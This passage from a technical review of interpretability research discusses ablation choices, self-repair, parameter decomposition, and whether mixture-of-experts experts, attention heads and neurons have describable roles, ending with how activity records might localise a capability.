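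The problem extends beyond experts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows mathematically that observing activations alone generally can't determine what changing them would do. Ordinary prompts reveal how the output varies only along the combinations of activations that occur, but an intervention can change activations in a direction that ordinary prompts never produce.

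In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A ranking based on observed activity put one SAE feature first and another 23rd. Removing the top feature altered the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd, but it barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their broader results agree with it. Predictions from gradients got the direction of a removal's effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe, a simple statistical model fitted to the activations. The probe probably failed in some cases because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change from removing features that were active earlier.

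Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found a similar gap with a probe that detects truthfulness (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026). When they removed features that mattered both to the probe and, according to gradients, to the model's answer, up to 27% of the model's true/false answers flipped. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

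Both studies used SAE features rather than heads, channels or experts. They still support choosing the active parts by their estimated effect, as Song and colleagues did, instead of by the size of their outputs.

### Removing unneeded parts in every combination

A stricter way to define need comes from parameter decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output. For every input, a subcomponent c has a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the subcomponent by

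m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. If g_c is 1, then m_c is always 1 and the subcomponent stays in full. If g_c is 0, then m_c can take any value from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may stay, go or shrink. The definition requires the model's output to remain about the same for every possible choice of the r's. In other words, any set of subcomponents that includes all the important ones must reproduce the output.

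This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. Removing both the part that adds 3 and the part that adds −3 leaves the output the same, so the weaker test would count both as unimportant. The stricter test also checks what happens when only one of them is removed. The output then changes by 3, so both parts count as important.

The stricter rule also excludes explanations that have nothing to do with how the model works. Suppose someone invents a component for every prompt in a dataset, each of which produces the model's answer to its prompt by itself, and adds one more, never marked as important, so that they all sum to the model's real weights. This lookup table passes if the test removes everything except the component for the current prompt. It fails once the components for other prompts may stay switched on, because they interfere with the answer. Explanations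 can also be combined if a decomposition satisfies the stricter rule, because the parts needed for two different prompts can run together and still give about the right output on both.

Researchers normally apply only the weaker test to sparse inference methods. Deja Vu skipped up to 75% of a model without losing accuracy, which showed that the model could do without all the skipped parts at once. Some of those parts might still have mattered individually and cancelled one another out. A channel that is exactly zero for a token automatically passes the strict test for that token, because removing or shrinking it changes nothing. This is another reason to trust the zeros of a ReLU model more than those that come from a threshold or a predictor.

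There are too many combinations to check them all, so the 2025 method tries random ones while training a small network to predict the importances, with a penalty for high values. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

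This model's decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 of them (2.1%) are important at any one token. The model's loss was 2.71 with its original weights and 2.94 when it ran only the subcomponents with an importance above zero. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important parts alone give a recognisable but clearly weaker version of the model.

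The strict condition held only loosely when an adversary chose which parts to remove. The researchers used KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the predictions moved. It was 0.83 after the adversary had searched for harmful combinations for 20 steps, and 25.3 after 160 steps. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts while leaving the rest in place can therefore wreck the output.

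Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but doubt that it should be complete, because an adversary can combine tiny, unrelated effects from many inactive parts into a large one, just as a thousand channels of size 0.01 with the same sign add up to 10. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how much robustness an explanation needs, but suggest judging it by the removals people are likely to make.

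The 2026 paper also distinguishes activity from importance, and this distinction applies to any record of activity. A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input and still be unimportant if later parts suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues expect more subcomponents to be active than important in general. However, their results don't directly provide a better list of heads, because the subcomponents they found in attention layers typically span several heads.

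### Parts that compensate for a removed one

Removing a part shows how the model behaves without it, but not necessarily what the part was doing. Other parts may change their outputs in response and compensate for some of the loss, which is called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how much each layer matters to the output of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They first measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raised the logit of the model's top answer. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how far the logit fell.

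They expected removing a layer to lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers would also lose information they relied on. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the loss. Researchers had previously suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, caused this kind of compensation, but this model had been trained without it.

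Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

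They traced possibly 30% of the repair to a division the model does before computing the logits. It divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits, without any part of the model having to detect that the head is missing.

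Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the remaining compensation isn't a reaction to the removal either, because the compensating parts were already opposing the removed part in the intact model. Suppose part A adds 5 to an answer's logit and part B responds by subtracting 2, giving a total of 3. Removing A also removes B's −2, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. B seems to have repaired some of the damage, although it only stopped subtracting.

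To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gave four models true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two channels accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. They then weakened the signal in those channels step by step. A part that switches on only when the signal is badly weakened should stay level at first and then jump, whereas a part that always opposes the signal should change in proportion to it. Of 81 later parts, 68 changed linearly. Of these, 52 changed in the direction expected if they opposed the signal, and the other 16 passed it on. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for heads.

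The researchers tested one kind of question and chose parts whose weights promoted or suppressed words about truth. Within those limits, a record of active parts would show more than older accounts of self-repair implied, because the compensating parts were active before the removal and so would be on the list. But a list without positive or negative signs wouldn't show that those parts were working against the answer.

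Self-repair also weakens negative results from removal tests, because a small effect shows that the model can work without a part, but not that the part did nothing when it was present. Engmann and colleagues found that OLMoE could lose most of its experts in one early layer with little damage. Those experts may have added little, or later layers may have compensated for the loss. *What MoE Routing Controls* mentions compensation as a possible reason for its own negative result.

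### What to put in a part's place

The result of removing a part also depends on whether researchers replace its output with zero (zero-ablation), its average output (mean-ablation) or, as McGrath and colleagues did, its output on another prompt (resample-ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a part's output.

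Suppose a head's output along some direction is 11 on the current prompt and averages 10 over all text. Zero-ablation removes the full 11, while mean-ablation removes only the 1 above average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero-ablation removes both a head's constant output and its response to the particular input, while mean-ablation removes only the response. A head that writes nearly the same thing everywhere can therefore look essential under zero-ablation and irrelevant under mean-ablation. The paper used zero-ablation because the versions of mean-ablation it tried barely distinguished between two groups of heads. Ablating either group lowered a score from about 60 to about 50.

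Replacing activations with zeros often gives similar results to replacing them with their averages. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B relies on for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from both methods on grammar tests in several models. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five model families, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the average activations were close to zero, so both methods substituted nearly the same values. In GPT-2, the averages were often well away from zero.

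The choice of replacement value matters much more when researchers keep a few parts and replace all the others than when they replace only those few. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the parts behind individual predictions. When it replaced only those parts, the results with zeros, means and resampled values were within seven percentage points of one another. When it kept those parts and replaced the rest, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values.

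Zeros gave the better-looking result because they also removed the parts that had opposed the answer. The answer's logit could then be higher than in the intact model, even if the remaining parts poorly explained how the model had reached that answer. This may also be partly why Drori found smaller circuits with zeros than with means. Normalisation can also misleadingly raise the answer's logit. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last layer could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

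Mean-ablation has its own weakness. Ahmad and colleagues found that the average value was neutral between "true" and "false" over a whole dataset, but not for each pair of statements. If a channel's value differed only slightly between the true and false versions, replacing it with the overall average could change it by several times that difference. The same replacement can therefore be a much stronger intervention on one prompt than on another.

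Skipping a head or channel has the same effect as setting its output to zero, so replacing the output with zero tests what would happen if sparse inference software skipped that part. Mean-ablation, which replaces the output with its average, comes closer to measuring how much a head's response to a particular prompt mattered. For a channel that is exactly zero on most tokens, the two replacements are nearly the same, because the channel's average is usually close to zero. An ordinary attention head writes something at every token, so an engineer has to decide which question to ask in order to interpret the result.

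## Do experts, heads and channels have roles that can be described?

An engineer who knows that expert 17 in layer 15 ran and affected the output still needs to know what that expert does. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether a short description can explain this. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, reported in April that one short sentence describes most experts well. In October, Lasy and colleagues reported that experts typically have several unrelated roles, and that such short descriptions predict poorly when an expert will run. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups tested their descriptions.

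### Channels inside the experts

Herbst and colleagues first studied the channels inside each expert using k-sparse probing, a method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023). A k-sparse probe uses the activations of only k channels to predict whether the current token has some property, such as being a verb. If a one-channel probe does about as well as a 64-channel probe, a single channel tracks the property. If it does much worse, the property is probably spread over many channels.

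They tested six mixture-of-experts models and six dense models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of mathematical typesetting, kinds of code and simple properties such as capital letters. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which had the property. They trained probes on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result for each concept.

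The experts scored higher on nearly every concept. Their lead was largest at k = 1, where one channel in the best expert often predicted the concept almost perfectly. OLMoE-1B-7B also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model of the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token, so the number of active parameters doesn't explain the difference. Scores were higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which runs a quarter, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

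However, taking the best result favours models with many experts. The best result among OLMoE's 1,024 experts would tend to be higher than the best among OLMo-7B's 32 layers even if nothing else differed. The same problem affects the trend with sparsity, because Mixtral has 256 experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144.

The probes for experts also used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router had therefore already done some of the sorting. This can also upset the balance between tokens with the property and tokens without it, which matters because of how F1 works. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found:

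F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share p of tokens with the property. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p). If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a probe that always answers "verb" has an F1 of 0.95 without using any channel.

The probing results are good evidence that, for many concepts, some expert has a channel that tracks the concept among the tokens that expert receives. They are much weaker evidence about a typical channel in a typical expert.

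### One label for each expert

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. They ran two million tokens of text through three models, in snippets of 32 tokens. For each expert, they kept the 40 snippets in which it made the largest contribution to any single token. They measured contribution as the length of the expert's output vector times the router's weight. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, 20 of these snippets and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and used it to generate a label of 3 to 12 words for the expert.

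To test a label, they gave it to the same language model with 20 other snippets. Ten were from the expert's own top 40, and ten were examples for other experts in the same layer. The model had to decide which snippets fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9.

Some of the labelled experts have very specific roles. One in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in mathematical typesetting, and its label scored a perfect 1.0. Another in the second-to-last layer handles the rules of role-playing games. The router mostly sends it words such as "and", "of" and "into", but its output favours words such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". It resembles the expert in Zhuo and colleagues' study that received common words and supplied features about algorithms.

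Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens. To support this numerically, they grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign of narrow tasks.

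The measure itself partly determines the result of this comparison. Suppose an expert promotes only "bee", while the rest of its layer promotes "bee" and "ant" equally. The expert looks the same as its layer if both words are in one insect cluster, but different if each word has its own cluster. Splitting clusters can raise the measured difference but never lower it, so finer clusters tend to give higher scores whether an expert's role is broad or narrow.

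They also tested whether the labels predict what experts do on new text. For each of 30 randomly chosen experts in OLMoE, they had a language model write 20 prompts from the expert's label alone. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the last "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They then ranked the layer's 64 experts by how much each one's output directly raised the target's logit.

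Each expert usually ranked first or among the top eight on prompts written from its label. It did not run in 80% of cases on prompts written for other experts in its layer, but this doesn't show selectivity, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts for each token and an expert picked at random would be idle 87.5% of the time. A place in the top eight also means little more than that the expert ran and helped. It is more informative that the experts ran consistently on prompts written from their labels, when chance would give 12.5%, and that they often ranked first. These results are evidence that the labels capture something, although nobody removed an expert to test whether the model needed it.

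### Several roles in one expert

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert has to handle several narrow topics, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. They ask whether the topics that share an expert are related. If they are, which the paper calls domain specialisation, one expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and "medicine" would be a fair label for it. If the topics are unrelated, which it calls superposed specialisation, an expert might handle diseases, electronic components and the endings of brand names, and no single label would fit.

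They give two reasons to expect the second arrangement. One is that two topics can interfere with each other if they often occur together and the same channels have to process both at once. Diseases and electronic components rarely occur together, so an expert can use the same channels for both with little interference.

The other reason is load balancing, a term usually included in the training objective to spread work evenly over the experts. If a batch of training text is mostly code, this term pushes the router to spread the code over all the experts instead of sending it to a few.

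*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* gives a simplified mathematical version of this effect. Write the vector of token i as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is whatever the tokens in the batch have in common and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. The router multiplies this vector by a matrix P to get a score for each expert. If Pμ is higher for some experts than for others, it pushes every token towards the same experts. Balancing the load therefore favours a P for which Pμ is about equal for all experts, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which experts win. If the common part is the topic of the batch, the router learns to ignore the topic.

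The paper found signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, whose training included a balancing term, but not in two models whose developers balanced the load in another way. So the amount of mixing may depend on a training choice. The argument also holds only if each batch covers few topics. OLMoE's batches held about four million tokens, enough to cover many topics, so the argument applies less clearly to OLMoE unless the load was balanced over smaller pieces of each batch.

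To test superposed specialisation, Lasy and colleagues used SAE features to represent narrow topics. For each expert, they estimated which 20 features contributed most to its selection. They had a language model describe each feature, grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, and counted the clusters containing each expert's features. The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Twenty features drawn at random would fall into 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters on average.

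Lasy and colleagues say the count should be 1 if experts specialise by domain. That standard is demanding, because a broad subject such as medicine could fill several of the 50 clusters. Still, eleven clusters are hard to describe with one short label. The gap between 11 and 16.6 also shows that an expert's features are more closely related than a random set.

Expert 2 of layer 12 in gpt-oss-20b, chosen at random, is a clear example of this mixture. Its features cover words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", programming and scientific notation, the last pieces of brand names, and electronic components such as "diode" and "resistor".

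### Describing when an expert runs

Their method for writing descriptions, RouterInterp, keeps the roles separate until the last step. It takes the 45 features that contribute most to an expert's selection. For each feature, it collects two sets of passages in which the feature is active, one where the expert ran and one where it didn't. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads both sets and writes one description that covers all the distinct cases. Comparing the sets helps it find what the router responds to, because a word that appears equally in both can't be the reason the router chose the expert.

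For each expert, another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then used only the description to judge which of 100 passages the expert had run in. The expert had run in 15 of them. Lasy and colleagues also scored two older approaches the same way: a lookup list of the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert, and labels written with Herbst and colleagues' method. The table gives the mean F1.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
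|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The token lists do only slightly better than a judge who ignores the passage. RouterInterp does clearly better, but its descriptions had an average precision of 0.47 on gpt-oss-20b, so on average the expert had not run in more than half of the passages that matched its description.

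Sorting passages by SAE feature improved the descriptions. When the language model was given ordinary passages in which the expert ran, without this sorting, the score on gpt-oss-20b was 0.42. Those descriptions were too broad, with a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.30. This weakens the hope that a record of active experts will remove the need for an SAE, because the best available descriptions of those experts depend on one.

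Longer descriptions also give diminishing returns. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description and raised the score by only about 0.03. A statistical predictor that doesn't have to produce readable text can use many more features. For layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, such a predictor scored 0.19 with one active SAE feature per token, 0.63 with 32 and 0.73 with 128. The router's choice evidently depends on many features, though this alone doesn't show that they are unrelated.

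### Why the scores conflict

Herbst and colleagues' labels for OLMoE mostly scored above 0.8 in their own test, yet the same method averaged 0.31 in the later one. Part of the drop comes from the mix of examples. With 10 positive and 10 negative snippets, a judge who always answers "active" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

With 15 positive and 85 negative passages, the precision is 0.15 and

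F1 = (2 × 0.15 × 1) / (0.15 + 1) = 0.26

A score of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and 0.49 is more impressive.

The mix of positive and negative examples also changes the scores of useful descriptions. Suppose a description matches 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. In the first test it gets 8 hits and 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. In the second it gets 12 hits and 17 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.55. Converted to a balanced test, RouterInterp's average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b would give an F1 of roughly 0.72.

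But the mix of positive and negative examples can't account for the whole drop. Among labels that score 0.80 in the balanced test, the mix most affects one that matches every positive example and half of the negative ones, and that label still scores 0.41 in the other test. The average on OLMoE was 0.31, and leaving out the labels so narrow that they scored zero, about 19% of the total, only raises it to about 0.38.

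The choice of examples probably explains much of the rest. An average OLMoE expert runs for about 250,000 of two million tokens. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested each label on the 40 snippets, out of about 62,500, in which the expert contributed most. A label can fit those snippets without describing most of what the expert does. In Lasy and colleagues' test, a passage counted as positive if it contained any token for which the expert ran.

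Some of Herbst and colleagues' labels failed because they were too narrow. One OLMoE expert responds to verbs after words such as "can" and "to", but the language model labelled it an expert in verbs of achievement because a few examples, such as "defeat" and "prevail", stood out. Every snippet that matched this label was a positive one, but the label missed nine out of ten positive snippets because their verbs were ordinary words such as "pull" and "call".

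The judges also followed different rules. Herbst and colleagues' judge accepted any snippet whose highlighted tokens fitted the label. Lasy and colleagues' judge scored each passage from 0 to 4 and counted 2 or more as a match. A shared word or broad subject scored only 1, so it did not count. On 150 passages, this judge agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The groups also used different language models, which may have had some effect.

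Lasy and colleagues' test is more relevant to reading a record of active parts, because such a record contains a 1 every time an expert runs, including the many times it adds little. An analyst could reasonably also store the size of each contribution and look only at the largest. Herbst and colleagues' labels would suit that approach, but a list of what ran doesn't include those sizes.

### Clean inside, mixed outside

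Both groups can be right about what they measured. An expert could have one channel that responds only to injuries and another that responds only to electronic components. A probe on either channel would find a single topic. But the router would select the expert for both topics, so a list of the selected experts would not distinguish the two.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied this with toy models that compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each number stands for a feature, and most are zero for any one input. In one comparison, a dense model compressed 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions, while mixture-of-experts models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

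The dense model stored more features than it had dimensions, so the features overlapped. The expert models stored closer to one feature per dimension, and the overlap shrank as the number of experts grew. Dividing the features among experts helps because a feature can interfere only with others in the same expert. The dense model rebuilt its inputs more accurately, though its advantage shrank with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues call the expert models more monosemantic, meaning only that the features overlap less. A feature could still be spread over several channels, so this result doesn't show that individual channels are readable.

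Another of their experiments shows that an expert can store a single feature without overlap and still be weak evidence that the feature is present in an input. They trained 100 models with ten experts each, where one expert ran for each input, and counted the features each expert stored without overlap. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no features this way, 387 stored one and 152 stored more. The experts that stored exactly one ran for 9.6% of all inputs and for 17.9% of the inputs that contained their feature. An analyst who saw in a record that one of these experts ran should therefore consider its feature only 1.9 times as likely as before. When the feature was the only one present, the expert ran 67% of the time. Most inputs contain other features too, which also affect the router's choice.

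These models are far simpler than a language model and use artificial data with independent features, but the same reasoning fits what Lasy and colleagues found. They point out that if features in the same expert share limited space, training favours a router that groups features that rarely occur at the same time. Pressure towards clean channels inside an expert could therefore make the reasons for selecting that expert more varied.

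Smaller experts should have less room for unrelated roles, as the designers of Monet hoped. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* used the smallest possible experts, each of which writes along a single direction. The paper calls such experts "monosemantic by construction", yet it could identify only 15% of them as specialists in one of ten categories, such as time, geography or finance. An expert that always writes the same vector has a fixed effect, but that effect needn't match any concept a person would name.

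### Paths through several layers

If single experts are too ambiguous, a sequence of experts might be clearer. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) defined a token's path as the sequence of first-choice experts, one from each layer. They followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Although the token was the same, colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list or quotation, and colons in clock times took visibly different paths.

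Their explanation starts from the way a router reads a token's vector. The router multiplies the vector by a matrix, so some directions in the vector have no effect on its scores. Ye and colleagues split the vector h exactly into two perpendicular parts:

h = h_vis + h_blind

The router selects experts using only h_vis, so changing h_blind can't affect its selection. In six models, information about the text's language, the token's identity and its position was mainly in h_blind, especially in the middle layers. This may explain why researchers often found only weak links between experts and these properties.

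The visible part also changes quickly from layer to layer. It predicted the current layer's first-choice expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35%. Ye and colleagues therefore argue that each layer sorts tokens by a different property. Each sorting is coarse, but several in a row can pick out something precise, much as a few yes-or-no questions can identify an object.

Researchers collected paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

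To check that the visible part was responsible, they sorted the vectors into 32 clusters per layer, once for each part and once for the whole vector, and grouped tokens that stayed together through all nine layers. A language model judged about 95% or more of the groups interpretable in all three cases, so that result isn't evidence in favour of paths. But the groups based on the visible part were not just repetitions of one word. In samples of ten tokens, they contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole vector.

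*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also found paths that mostly handled punctuation, people's names or verbs of speech such as "said". It found them both in ordinary models and in its own design, which encourages neighbouring layers to choose the same expert. So two groups have found more recognisable roles in paths than earlier work found in single experts.

Paths are difficult to describe because there are so many. Nine layers with 32 experts allow 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, first-choice paths, and a sample of ten million tokens can include only a tiny fraction of them. Not all paths are equally likely, but *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* still measured an entropy of 22.2 bits for ordinary routing, which corresponds to about 4.8 million equally common paths. An analyst who described the common paths would still often meet one that nobody had described. The software would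 also have to store the router's scores, or at least their order, because a plain list of active experts doesn't record which one was the first choice.

An expert's role may also depend on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating an answer. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* found that in deep layers, unrelated prompts could activate almost identical sets of experts. The sets diverged during generation, and experts that had hardly run on the prompts mattered. A description based only on prompts could miss the role of such an expert.

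### Attention heads

Heads have better-known roles than experts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists several roles that researchers have found by swapping activations between prompts. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a previous-token head, which passes information about each token to the next position. Name-mover heads copy names, successor heads continue sequences such as days of the week, and retrieval heads fetch information from far back in a long text.

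These names describe what a head does in contexts the researchers chose, and most heads seem to do other things elsewhere. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten SAE features most closely associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two tasks. This estimate could be too high if people missed what a head's features had in common, or too low if some of the 14 heads have a rarer second task.

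The researchers checked one of the mixed heads without using an SAE. They wrote a test set for each of two tasks that the head appeared to perform, then removed each head in its layer, one at a time. Removing this head reduced performance the most on both sets. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablation can show that such a head is important without showing which of its functions mattered. It adds that each head appears to have more functions in larger models.

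Even a rough classification of heads can change with the text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of each head's attention in *From Rigid to Dynamic*. This entropy is zero if all the weight goes to one place and rises as the weight spreads out. To save time, they calculated it between blocks of tokens instead of single tokens. They call a head rigid on a given input if its entropy is at most 0.00001 in every segment, and dynamic otherwise. This limit is strict, since a rigid head must put more than 99.9999% of its weight on one block.

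In Llama-3.1-8B, the same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another. Xu and colleagues conclude that software has to classify heads while it processes each text. This challenges methods such as RedKnot, which sorts heads in advance and treats each type differently. With Xu and colleagues' approach, Llama averaged 48.6 on a set of long-text tests, compared with 48.9 with full attention. None of the other methods tested sorted heads in advance, so the comparison doesn't measure how much doing so would lower the score.

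However, a head can change type without changing role. A head that copies names might put all its weight on the start of a text that contains no names, and spread its weight over a text with many. It would count as rigid on the first text and dynamic on the second while doing the same job on both. One unusual segment is also enough to make a head dynamic. The finding is better evidence that a head's role is conditional than that it changes.

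### Single channels

Channels are the smallest parts listed in most records, and some have clear roles. Gurnee and colleagues searched for such channels in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found channels that were active almost only in French text, in US patent documents or in code written in Go. Many other programming languages also use the word "return", but the Go channel responded to it only in Go code. An engineer who saw a channel like this in the record would learn something definite about the context.

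They found the opposite in early layers, where channels help to join tokens into words and phrases. One channel in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. The model can still tell such phrases apart by combining channels. In a 1-billion-parameter model, three channels each responded to "social security" and to other things, but the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. An activity record omits the activation sizes used in this sum.

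Gurnee and colleagues also show how easily a researcher can mislabel a channel. They looked at the 20 strongest examples in ten billion tokens of text for the channel that responded to "prime factors". Sixteen were the same fragment of a German word, so someone who read only those 20 examples would have labelled it a German channel. Herbst and colleagues' labels for experts could be wrong for the same reason, because they also come from the strongest examples.

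A high probe score can mislead too. One channel identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the rest were on section headings, which hardly affected the score because they were rare among the random tokens used as negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues believe that their French channel has only one role, but they note that proving it would require checking billions of tokens for rare exceptions and deciding what counts as French. The channel also responds to French names in English text.

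A channel with a clear role doesn't necessarily have a large effect. Setting a French channel to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 channels, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

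## Can activity records localise a capability or a fault?

Capability localisation means finding a small set of parts that one ability depends on and other abilities do not. Kiruluta expects activity records to help with this, for example by letting researchers compare the parts that run for coding prompts with those that run for other tasks. The comparison is easy to make, but two lists of active parts can differ or agree for reasons unrelated to the ability.

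### A procedure for finding an ability's parts

Suppose an engineer wants to find the experts that a model needs for arithmetic. A sound test has five steps.

1. Record which experts run on prompts that need arithmetic and on matched prompts that don't. "Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many does he have?" could be paired with "Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. What fruit does he have?"
2. For each expert, compare the share of tokens for which it ran in the two sets, and keep the experts with the largest differences.
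3. Repeat the comparison for those experts on new prompts.
4. Remove the experts that passed and measure the damage to arithmetic. Then restore them, remove equally many random experts from the same layers that run about as often, and measure again.
5. Measure the damage to other abilities in both cases.

The activity record is needed only for the first three steps, which produce a list of candidates. If removing random experts hurts arithmetic as much as removing the candidates does, the candidates have no special connection with arithmetic. The random experts should run about as often as the candidates, because removing a rarely used expert leaves most tokens unaffected. If removing the candidates hurts other abilities as much as arithmetic, the engineer has found parts that the model needs in general. The result also depends on what replaces the missing output and on how far other parts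 compensate.

The prompts need to be closely matched because their wording also affects the record. *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B with sequences of random tokens. The researchers replaced the first 512 to 1,024 tokens of one sequence with the opening of another, then compared the two sequences' activations at token 2,049. The activations were more similar when the shared opening was longer, even though the text was meaningless. The length of the opening explained only about 13% of the variation, so it is one influence among many. But if every arithmetic prompt begins with the same instructions and the other prompts don't, some of the "arithmetic" experts may be responding to the instructions.

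An activity record should cover the model's answer as well as the prompt. In *GLASS*, Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues (2025) studied methods that choose a set of channels from the prompt and keep it fixed while the model writes. When the prompt is short and the answer is long, the channels the model needs drift away from that set. To correct for this, they averaged two rankings of the channels, one from the prompt and one from text the model had written with no prompt. With half the channels running, this lowered Llama 3 8B's perplexity on long answers from 5.25 to 4.03, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 5.08 to 5.54. It made almost no difference on multiple-choice questions.

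A ranking made without any prompt improved most of the models, so many of the channels that matter for a coding answer probably matter for most other text as well. A list of channels from coding prompts is therefore little evidence of where the coding capability is located until the engineer has compared it with lists from other prompts.

### What chance alone produces

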